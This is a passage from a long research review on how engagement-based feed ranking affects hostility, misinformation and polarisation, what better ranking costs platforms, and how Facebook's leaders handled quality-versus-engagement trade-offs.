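A company's launch records would contain many changes that could test this view. The relevant details are each change's measured gain in quality, its measured loss in engagement and whether leaders approved it. If they approved large gains in quality at losses of 0.2% or 0.3% of sessions, the limit the sceptics describe would matter little. If they rejected any change with a loss much above zero, however large the gain in quality, the sceptics would be right about that company. Companies seldom publish the changes they rejected,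 so the public record overstates how often quality and engagement rise together.

A second test is when rankings change. Technical optimists expect rankings to improve when models improve, even if the same people stay in charge. Sceptics expect a company to use better models mostly to increase engagement. They expect the weight given to quality to change when the owner, the chief executive or the financial pressure changes, even if the model stays the same. If a company raised that weight after getting a better survey model and kept it there through a year of falling revenue, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view.

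## Does engagement ranking lower the quality of posts and discussion?

An owner's refusal to give quality more weight matters only if engagement ranking makes feeds worse. The models of Immorlica and colleagues and of Germano and colleagues predict different effects for different readers and subjects, so theory can't settle whether it does. The experimental evidence is firmer on hostility than on accuracy. Ranked feeds on Twitter, X, Bluesky and an Indian video platform contained more hostile or toxic posts than the alternatives researchers compared them with, although a chronological feed on Twitter contained a slightly higher share of abusive posts. But Facebook and Instagram users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources when Meta gave them a chronological feed.

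### More hostility in ranked feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 without the company's help (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 806 American users, who took part 1,730 times in all. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, and the user rated them all in random order.

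In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological feed, so the ranked feed did not limit people to their own side.

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political result supports the technical optimists' claim that engagement and considered judgement differ.

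The team then simulated a feed ranked by those answers. It scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed, as one would expect if partisans approve of them. Many tweets tied on the three-point scale, and when the team broke ties against hostile tweets, the resulting feed satisfied users just as well, with much less hostility and without favouring their own side more. But the team had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from and didn't measure lost engagement, so the results don't show how such a feed would perform on the whole platform.

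More recent evidence from X also suggests that engagement ranking shows users more hostile posts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from election day in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o operated each account as a fictional American with a set age, home and political outlook, and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Classifiers labelled 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed as toxic, and the share was 39% higher in the For You feed. Posts that set social groups against each other made up 14.0% of the chronological feed, and their share was 32% higher in the For You feed.

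The averages combine very different results. The For You feed raised the share of toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but made no significant difference for right-leaning ones. The effects may not be the same size for ordinary users, because all the accounts were new and GPT-4o was instructed to react to at least one post in five. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison reflects changes in which posts were available as well as in their order.

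A team led by the psychologist William Brady wrote its own ranking formula so that it didn't have to rely on a company's hidden one. It used Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the team randomly assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election. After the election, the largest increase was nearly 80%.

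Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts or with moral and emotional ones. A small group writes and reacts to most of these posts, and a ranking that counts reactions shows the posts to everyone else, as in Germano and colleagues' model.

### Who sees the toxic posts

Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) has the largest sample of any of these experiments. An Indian platform resembling TikTok, which Kalra calls TipTop, replaced its ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and left 6 million on the normal feed. Kalra measured quality by the number of toxic political posts people saw, mostly attacks on India's Muslim minority. Over a month, the random feed cut that number by 27% and time spent on the platform by 35%.

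Part of the drop in toxic views on the random feed came from users seeing fewer posts overall. Users on the normal feed viewed about 247 posts in the month, 19 of them toxic. Those on the random feed viewed 35 fewer posts, including about 5 fewer toxic ones, so the toxic share fell from about 7.7% to 6.5%. The ranking did make the mix of posts worse, but by less than the drop in toxic views alone would suggest.

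On the random feed, users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer of them. Users who had seen the fewest saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, because the ranking had been showing them fewer posts they didn't want.

Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, found a similar split on Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities. In its largest politics community, users post news articles and comment on them. Until 2017 Reddit published its code, and Moehring reconstructed the formula that ordered the posts from it:

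score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in seconds/45,000

A post with more upvotes than downvotes needs ten times as many net votes every 12.5 hours to keep its score. When two posts have almost the same score, which one ranks higher is nearly random, so comparing them shows the effect of position alone. Moving from second place to first raised a post's comments by 43.6%.

Moehring combined these estimates with records of what active users had commented on, and simulated a feed that put the top 25 posts in the order most likely to make each user comment. Moehring measured an article's quality by its publisher's credibility, as scored by six rating organisations. In the simulation, people who usually commented on credible publishers kept doing so, while those who usually commented on less credible ones saw even more of them.

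A simpler model covering over 180,000 users showed the same pattern. It recommended credible publishers to most users more often than Reddit's own ranking did, but recommended low-credibility publishers to a sizeable minority more than half the time. No one on Reddit used either feed, but the simulations suggest that the average quality of news can be a misleading measure of engagement ranking's effect, because a small change in the average may combine a gain for many readers with a large loss for others.

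### What Facebook found in its own data

A 2020 internal Facebook analysis, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, compared posts' reach with users' answers to the "good for the world" survey. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were rated good less often than average and bad more often. Another internal analysis, from 2019, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system.

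After Facebook began publishing its 20 most-viewed posts and links, the Integrity Institute, an outside organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, found that 60% to 80% of those from 2021 and 2022 failed basic tests. For example, the account was anonymous or had copied its material from someone else.

These findings describe a correlation among posts that people have already seen, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that such correlations can mislead. For example, engagement and quality are uncorrelated across a set of nine posts, one for each combination of 1, 2 or 3 points for engagement and 1, 2 or 3 for quality. If a feed shows only the six posts whose two scores add up to at least 4, the correlation among those six is −0.5, because a post with a low score on one measure needs a high score on the other to be shown.

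Facebook's ranking used both engagement and quality, so its data could contain some of this effect. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop nevertheless thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship between engagement and quality. Many considered it large. They said it was strongest for posts that spread through long chains of resharing, and several found it stronger for politics and health than for other subjects.

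### More untrustworthy posts in chronological feeds

The best-known contrary result comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which Meta and outside academics moved consenting users from the normal ranking to a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports that these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the rise in the share of content from untrustworthy sources at 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

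If the number of posts people viewed fell in line with time spent, Facebook users saw about 36% more untrustworthy posts in total on the chronological feed (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36), and Instagram users saw about 8% more. In that case, the ranking reduced the number of untrustworthy posts people saw as well as their share of the feed. However, the chronological feed also reduced the amount of uncivil content people saw on Facebook, which supports the critics.

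Twitter's long-running group of users on a chronological feed showed the contrary result in a milder form. The 2022 analysis found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users on the normal feed, but the share of posts that were "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. They therefore saw roughly a third fewer such posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). Whether the chronological feed is better depends on whether one cares about the share of posts that are abusive or the number a person sees in a day.

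*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews behavioural research and concludes that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and that algorithms are not largely responsible for it. Moehring's and Kalra's results partly fit this view, since in both studies users who already favoured bad posts account for much of the exposure. But in both, ranking by engagement shows those users more of these posts.

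### What the comparisons leave in

Switching to a chronological feed removes the quality terms in a company's ranking as well as the predictions of engagement. Cunningham and colleagues note that both Meta's and Twitter's normal feeds had such quality terms. As an invented example, suppose untrustworthy sources supply 3.4% of a chronological feed, 5% of a feed ranked by engagement alone and 2% of a feed ranked by engagement with a penalty for such sources. A user who moves from the penalised feed to the chronological one sees the untrustworthy share rise by 70%, as on Facebook. But the penalised feed has the lower share only because of the penalty, since ranking by engagement alone makes the feed worse than the chronological one.

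Facebook's penalties were also unusually strong at the time. Meta introduced 63 emergency election measures from around early November 2020, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that emergency changes to the ranking reduced misinformation, and they object that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes. The experiment therefore partly compared a chronological feed with one ranked under emergency measures. Courthouse News reports that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors but had no right to approve the results before publication.

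The way researchers identify untrustworthy sources also makes Facebook's ranking look better. The University of Technology Sydney points out that Meta-backed research on that election counted anything fact-checkers and matching software had missed as trustworthy. Facebook also used fact-checkers' labels in its ranking, so the measure mostly covers content the ranking was already designed to demote. The missed material can be important. One estimate puts the total impact of unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines at 46 times that of flagged ones.

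A chronological feed also gives a skewed sample of what people write. It favours accounts that post frequently, and Moehring notes that sorting by time often promotes many low-quality posts that votes would otherwise push down. It also depends on whom the user follows, which earlier ranking has influenced. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied people who moved from X's chronological feed to its ranked one. After about seven weeks, these people had followed enough new accounts that their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Some of the ranking's effect therefore remains in the feed that researchers use as a comparison.

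TipTop's random feed avoids this last problem because it doesn't depend on whom people follow, and the Bluesky experiment avoids the hidden quality terms. Both experiments found more toxic or hostile posts under engagement ranking. None of these experiments isolates its effect on accuracy in the same way.

### Different measures of quality

The studies also disagree because they count different things.

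| Platform and period | Comparison feed | What the researchers counted | Feed with the higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | Chronological | Political tweets hostile to the other side | Ranked |
| X, 2024 | Chronological | Toxic posts | Ranked |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Chronological | Moral outrage | Ranked |
| TipTop | Random | Toxic political posts | Ranked |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological | Posts from untrustworthy sources | Chronological |
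| Twitter, 2022 analysis | Chronological | "Marginally abusive" posts | Chronological |
| X, 2023 | Chronological | Posts from news outlets | Chronological |

The two Twitter results can both be true. A tweet can mock the other party without being abusive enough for the company to limit its spread, and such a tweet still gets replies. Companies have focused mostly on demoting the kinds of bad post that they can define and justify demoting, so engagement has the most influence on the ranking of posts that fall just short of those definitions. Elon Musk also bought the company between the two studies, so its rules may have changed.

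Gauthier and colleagues had hundreds of X users run a browser extension in the summer of 2023 that recorded the first 100 posts in each user's chronological and ranked feeds. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27% and the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. The share of news is an imperfect measure of quality, since news outlets can be wrong and activists right, but a feed with less than half as much news probably tells its readers less about events.

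### What people write and share

Seeing more hostile posts doesn't quickly lead people to write more of them. Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed on Bluesky had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared over the eight weeks.

When the feed on TipTop was random, people saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer. They were 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they did see, which suggests that those who wanted such posts looked harder for them. Users who had rarely seen toxic posts did not share more of them when the random feed showed them more. Using a model fitted to these data, Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, so most toxic sharing seems to reflect users' settled tastes.

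Discussion under a post may be more sensitive to ranking. In Moehring's simulations of Reddit, ranking by predicted comments slightly raised the share of negative comments for the average user. With personalised ranking, the share rose most among people who preferred low-credibility publishers. Negative comments were more often toxic and more often expressed anger or disgust. The change in tone is a prediction based on data from real comments.

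None of these experiments measured how writers adapt to a change in ranking. TipTop changed the feed for only 1% of its users, so its creators had no reason to make different videos. Twitter's chronological group read tweets by people who were writing for everyone else's ranked feed. If ranking has led people to write angrier posts, those posts appear in both feeds, so comparing the feeds would not reveal the effect.

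Newspaper headlines can show how writers adapt, because the same article often has one headline in print and another online. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched such pairs from eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. The online headlines were more negative and used more partisan language, which Shen measured by comparing their phrases with those used by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Most leaned further left than their print versions, but *The Wall Street Journal*'s leaned further right.

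The slant of online headlines moved towards that of print as soon as Facebook announced, on 19 July 2022, that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Online readers' tastes are unlikely to have changed overnight, so the timing suggests that editors had been writing partly for the ranking. The gap in negativity did not change, so the gloomier tone of online headlines probably had other causes, such as what makes readers click.

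Shen then built a model of readers, Facebook and publishers. It implies that Facebook's ranking made the reward for slant roughly three times what readers' preferences alone would have produced, and that about 90% of the extra online slant would disappear without this boost. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how editors compete for attention. The change in July 2022 is more direct evidence, but it is a single event, and other news that month could have affected headlines. Slanted wording can also be accurate, since two headlines can truthfully describe the same vote in the language of opposite parties.

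### What people believe and feel

Effects on attitudes are smaller and harder to detect. In Milli and colleagues' audit, participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side immediately after reading political tweets from Twitter's ranked feed than after reading chronological ones. This is a reaction to individual tweets and may fade within the hour. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation or political attitudes after up to three months on a chronological feed. Kalra's survey in India also found no difference in political attitudes.

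Gauthier and colleagues have an explanation for some of these null results. Between July and September 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect.

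The asymmetry probably arises because people keep following the accounts they found through the ranking. X's ranked feed promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and users who switched to it followed more accounts run by conservative activists. Turning the ranking off didn't undo those follows. An experiment that only turns ranking off, as Meta's did, can therefore find no effect even if the ranking has already changed people's views. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, which could explain some of the asymmetry. A shift to the right is also not in itself a decline in quality.

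Affective polarisation didn't change in either direction on X. On Bluesky, the engagement feed led users to think their network was more hostile to the other party. They also thought the network was less tolerant of toxic language than it really was, according to Kellogg Insight. Brady suggests this was because they had seen so many people objecting to such language.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed and left the rest alone. This changed users' feelings towards the other party (affective polarisation). Switching a whole ranking system on or off also changes the news, entertainment and activism in a feed, which makes the effect of the hostile posts much harder to detect.

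## What better ranking costs a platform

A company that accepts that engagement ranking makes its feed more hostile will still want to know what it would lose by changing it. Until recently only the companies could find out, because nobody else could change a feed. Researchers can now use browser extensions to reorder a feed before it appears on the screen. In one of these experiments, participants saw far fewer advertisements on Facebook. In another, participants spent more time on X but less on Facebook and Reddit. The companies' own tests suggest that an early loss can turn into a gain after a few months.

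### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the outside experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They took three ranking algorithms from a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American users saw either their normal feeds or feeds altered by one of the five algorithms. Each algorithm worked on Facebook, X and Reddit at once.

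- Uprank Bridging moves up posts and comments that a classifier rates as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves down insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with others that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
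- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the normal feeds. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the rest in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
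| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Overall, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

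As part of the fall in affective polarisation, the gap in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the rankers reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. The 1.5-point change is not significant at the 5% level on its own, but the change in the full index is.

The overall figures for time probably leave out three of the five rankers, because they match, to within 0.001 of a minute, the figures that Stray and colleagues give for the two Uprank Bridging rankers combined. A simple average of all five is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The signs are the same as in the overall figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

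Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit using the computers in the study, so the published changes in time spent amount to about −7%, +11% and −11%. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement "small and sometimes positive". They are small in minutes, since 0.37 of a minute is 22 seconds, but a company that worries about losing 0.1% of its sessions would not call any of them small. If time fell by 7% across all of Meta's apps and revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose more than $4 billion a quarter. However, Facebook was the only Meta app in the experiment, which covered only desktop use.

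### Can a platform have more of both?

Stray and colleagues conclude from the result on X that platforms are not always on the Pareto frontier, the set of feeds where any improvement for society hurts the business. A company that hasn't reached the frontier can improve both quality and business results for a while. In the earlier example where better posts bring people back, sessions peak when the quality score has a weight of 0.3, so a company that raises the weight from zero gains both sessions and quality until it reaches 0.3.

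The ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the best candidate for such an improvement. It reduced affective polarisation, raised time spent on X by about 16% and did not significantly worsen people's experiences. On Facebook and Reddit, it reduced time spent. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in its blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that nobody on the project knows why X differed. X may have been tuning its feed for something other than time, such as replies.

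The experiment can't show which platform's feed reduced polarisation, because every ranker changed the feeds on all three. Participants may also have shifted their time between platforms. Among those who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the loss of time on Facebook almost disappears. Some of the time Facebook lost in the full sample could therefore have gone to X, and a platform might see a different result if it were the only one to change its ranking.

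A well-meant ranker won't necessarily reduce polarisation. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the idea behind Community Notes, cut time on X by about 17% without a significant effect on polarisation.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall. The index combines their answers on whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the fall. The blog post gives two explanations: the team had not tested the rankers on users first, and more news about the other party is "just kind of a downer". Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts the same combination of more time and a worse experience for a moreish feed, so the extra minutes on X don't prove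 that users were better served.

The participants were unusual. The team approached more than 250,000 people to recruit its sample, accepted only those who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, and received 3,739 answers to the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, though, which keeps the comparison fair. Participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Partly for that reason, the team expects that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted these rankers everywhere. By the same reasoning, any loss of time spent on the platform could also be larger.

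### The price of hiding hostile posts

The other experiments mostly remove something from the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. One version of the experiment moved any post with at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. Participants in that version saw 91% fewer such posts over a week and ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

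*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, reported no significant change in time spent, daily sessions, likes or reposts. People with the cleaner feed liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group. With only 727 participants, this part of the experiment couldn't distinguish that drop of about a sixth from chance.

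The result had changed by the time the paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. According to ScienceBlog, they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The final version therefore doesn't support the claim that cleaning up a feed costs a platform nothing, as the first version would have.

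It is also unclear whether people missed the hostility itself. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Moving political posts down the feed might therefore reduce engagement even when the posts are polite.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. For about half of them, a browser extension spent six weeks hiding any text on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube that an algorithm scored above 0.3 for toxicity. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten raters would call the text toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies.

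Participants spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

Because any interference with a finely tuned feed might lower engagement, whatever the extension hides, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues separately surveyed 4,120 people, using posts that were not tailored to them. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although doing so earned them nothing. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though they didn't ask for more to read one that merely contained swearing. Toxic posts can therefore attract clicks from people who would rather not have seen them.

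### A null result on Nextdoor

Two much larger trials found no loss. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) worked with Nextdoor, a network where neighbours talk under their real names. Each trial covered 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor filtered comments only after someone had reported them, which cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and hid the worst from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, with no significant change in visits, posts viewed or advertisements viewed over 60 days.

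Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering may be a low-risk choice for a platform, but Nextdoor had very little offensive content to filter. Before the second trial, about one in every 1,700 posts that people viewed counted as offensive, whereas Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid 7% of items. Removing almost all of so few posts would be unlikely to change much.

Even a trial with 100,000 users may be too small to measure what the change costs a platform. Ad views fell by about 5% more in the filtered group than in the control group, but the published averages and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 11% to a gain of 1 or 2%. For visits, the interval runs from a loss of nearly 3% to a gain of 1%. A team with a 0.1% limit on losses couldn't tell from this trial whether it had stayed within that limit.

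The trials also had conflicting results on what people write. On Nextdoor, users who saw fewer offensive posts did not write fewer themselves. Users received no notice when their posts were hidden, which Grüning and Katsaros think is why behaviour didn't change.

Some improvements in discussion quality happen largely because people use the platform less. When an Indian platform replaced its ranking with random posts, users shared fewer toxic posts. Kalra attributes more of this drop to users viewing fewer posts than to users being less likely to share the toxic posts they saw. A company can't get the first part of that benefit without losing engagement.

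### What the companies found

Companies can run tests with millions of users for years, and the few public results suggest that better ranking reduces activity at first but increases it later. Facebook gave a random group of users, which staff called the "minimal integrity holdout", a ranking with fewer quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that this group was more active than other users by most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active after two years. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to carry advertisements.

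When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. It had recovered by three months, and then rose above that of users who still had the old ranking.

These two tests are the best evidence that quality can be profitable, but they concern clickbait, ad farms and tabloid videos, so they don't show that a platform would gain from demoting partisan insults.

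Two other Facebook tests measured outcomes closer to discussion quality. In 2020 the company started using predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. In a 2022 analysis, it tested a model that predicted which posts people would dislike, based partly on how often they clicked the small cross that dismisses a post. Using the model cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%, and a survey measure of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Cunningham and colleagues give no engagement figures for either test, so the public does not know how much engagement, if any, Facebook lost.

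How these results became public affects how far to trust them, because neither leaks nor executives' accounts give a fair sample of the tests that companies have run. The one-month Facebook figure comes from leaked documents and the two-year result from a journalist's book, and Cunningham and colleagues give no size for the later decline. People usually leak documents that embarrass the company. The YouTube story comes from a YouTube executive quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr, and an executive is more likely to tell a story in which watch time eventually recovered than one in which it never did.

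### Why a launch test can reject a change that pays

An invented curve that roughly fits YouTube's two published results shows the problem with short tests. Suppose a demotion costs 0.8% of watch time immediately, because people click on less. Users then gradually notice that the videos are better and come back more often, which eventually adds 1.2%. The change after *t* weeks is:

change in watch time = −0.8% + 1.2% × (1 − e^(−*t*/10))

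| Weeks since the change | Watch time that week | Average since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.58% | −0.69% |
| 3 | −0.49% | −0.64% |
| 13 | +0.07% | −0.27% |
| 26 | +0.31% | −0.03% |
| 104 | +0.40% | +0.28% |

A two-week launch test would show a loss of more than half a percent, and a team that allows losses of at most 0.1% would drop the change. The weekly loss ends after about 11 weeks, but the earlier losses still have to be made up, so a team with a six-month target for total watch time would narrowly miss it. After two years the company is clearly better off. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a curve of roughly this length is plausible.

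A team could look for the benefit directly by testing whether fewer users leave. In the earlier example, a better feed cut the monthly loss of users from 2% to 1.9%. After two weeks, 99.05% of the users who started with the better feed would still be there, against 99.00% of the others. The company would need about 600,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After a year, the gap would be about one percentage point, and 28,000 users in each group would be enough. The 2% drop in time spent shows up at once, so a short test measures that drop much better than it measures the benefit of keeping more users.

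The opposite mistake will pass the same test. If Facebook had proposed removing its clickbait penalty and judged the result after a month, it would have seen a 0.4% gain in impressions. A company that makes hundreds of decisions this way can gradually strip the quality from its feed through launches that each look successful, and only a long holdout will reveal the loss.

However, a company can't assume that an early loss from a seemingly better feed will reverse. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Some losses also take time to appear.

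### From time spent to revenue

Most of these results measure time spent, which can be a poor guide to revenue. On Facebook, hiding toxic text reduced advertisements seen by three times as much as it reduced time spent. Using typical 2022 advertising prices, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the platforms lost a total of $440 across the study's users over the six weeks, or about 1.5 cents per user per day on Facebook and 0.1 cents on Twitter. To keep its revenue unchanged, Facebook would have had to charge about 37% more for each remaining advertisement, and Twitter about 6% more.

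Advertisers might pay more for a cleaner feed, but these experiments didn't test that. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect they would pay little extra. They note that the price of a thousand advertisements on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover had alarmed advertisers, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Stray and colleagues left advertisements where they were in the feed and did not report whether the number people saw changed, so even the extra time on X can't be converted into revenue.

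While the extension hid toxic text, participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A company that hides such text may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals that don't. If all of them hid it, users would have fewer places to find the arguments they wanted, and each company might lose less.

These experiments also don't measure how creators would respond, because they changed the feed for too few people to affect what was worth posting. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, some creators would make better posts to win back their place, which could lower the cost, though others might raise it by taking their audiences elsewhere. To measure these effects, the company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or subject, rather than for individual viewers, and compare it with one it had left alone.

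## What companies did when quality and engagement conflicted

Once a company knows roughly how much it would lose by ranking better, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. These decisions are the most direct evidence on whether the owner's goal limits what a ranking model can do. Facebook's staff have leaked far more than any other company's, so most of the known decisions are Facebook's, and the record on other companies is much less detailed.

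### Paid raters and a softened penalty

Facebook's engineers learned early that a like before reading an article was a much weaker sign of the reader's opinion than a like afterwards. Carrigan's *the rise of human centred data science at facebook* (2016) reproduces a Slate passage on how the company responded. In summer 2014, Adam Mosseri's team began paying several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office every day and write a short paragraph about each story in their feeds. Mosseri wanted to find posts that people loved but hadn't reacted to, which the ranking would otherwise push down. This "feed quality panel" grew to about 600 Americans before Facebook extended it to other countries in 2015, according to MarTech's *Facebook’s Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide*.

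In February 2016, Facebook began ranking stories by both how likely a user was to want to see them and how likely the user was to react to them. It warned that publishers could lose traffic if users clicked on stories more often than they said they wanted to see them. That August it demoted clickbait. Fortune (2016) notes that such headlines get lots of clicks, although 80% of readers surveyed preferred "genuine" posts. Facebook must have expected to lose some clicks, at least at first, but it gave no figure. These changes show that it would spend money to find out what users thought, which is a weaker test of its commitment to quality than giving up engagement would be.

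In June 2017, Facebook announced a penalty for links from a tiny group of people who shared vast numbers of public posts every day (Mosseri, 2017, *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed*). Their links tended to be clickbait, sensationalism or misinformation. Staff had also proposed penalties for hyperactive users internally. Leaders accepted the idea but cut the penalty by 80%. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that executives largely shelved the company's research on how it polarised users. Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive, called such efforts "paternalistic". He objected on principle, or perhaps for political reasons, more than out of concern for engagement.

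### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook's product managers the goal of "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) use leaked documents to describe the points system behind it. A like earned one point. A reaction such as an angry face, or a reshare without text, earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

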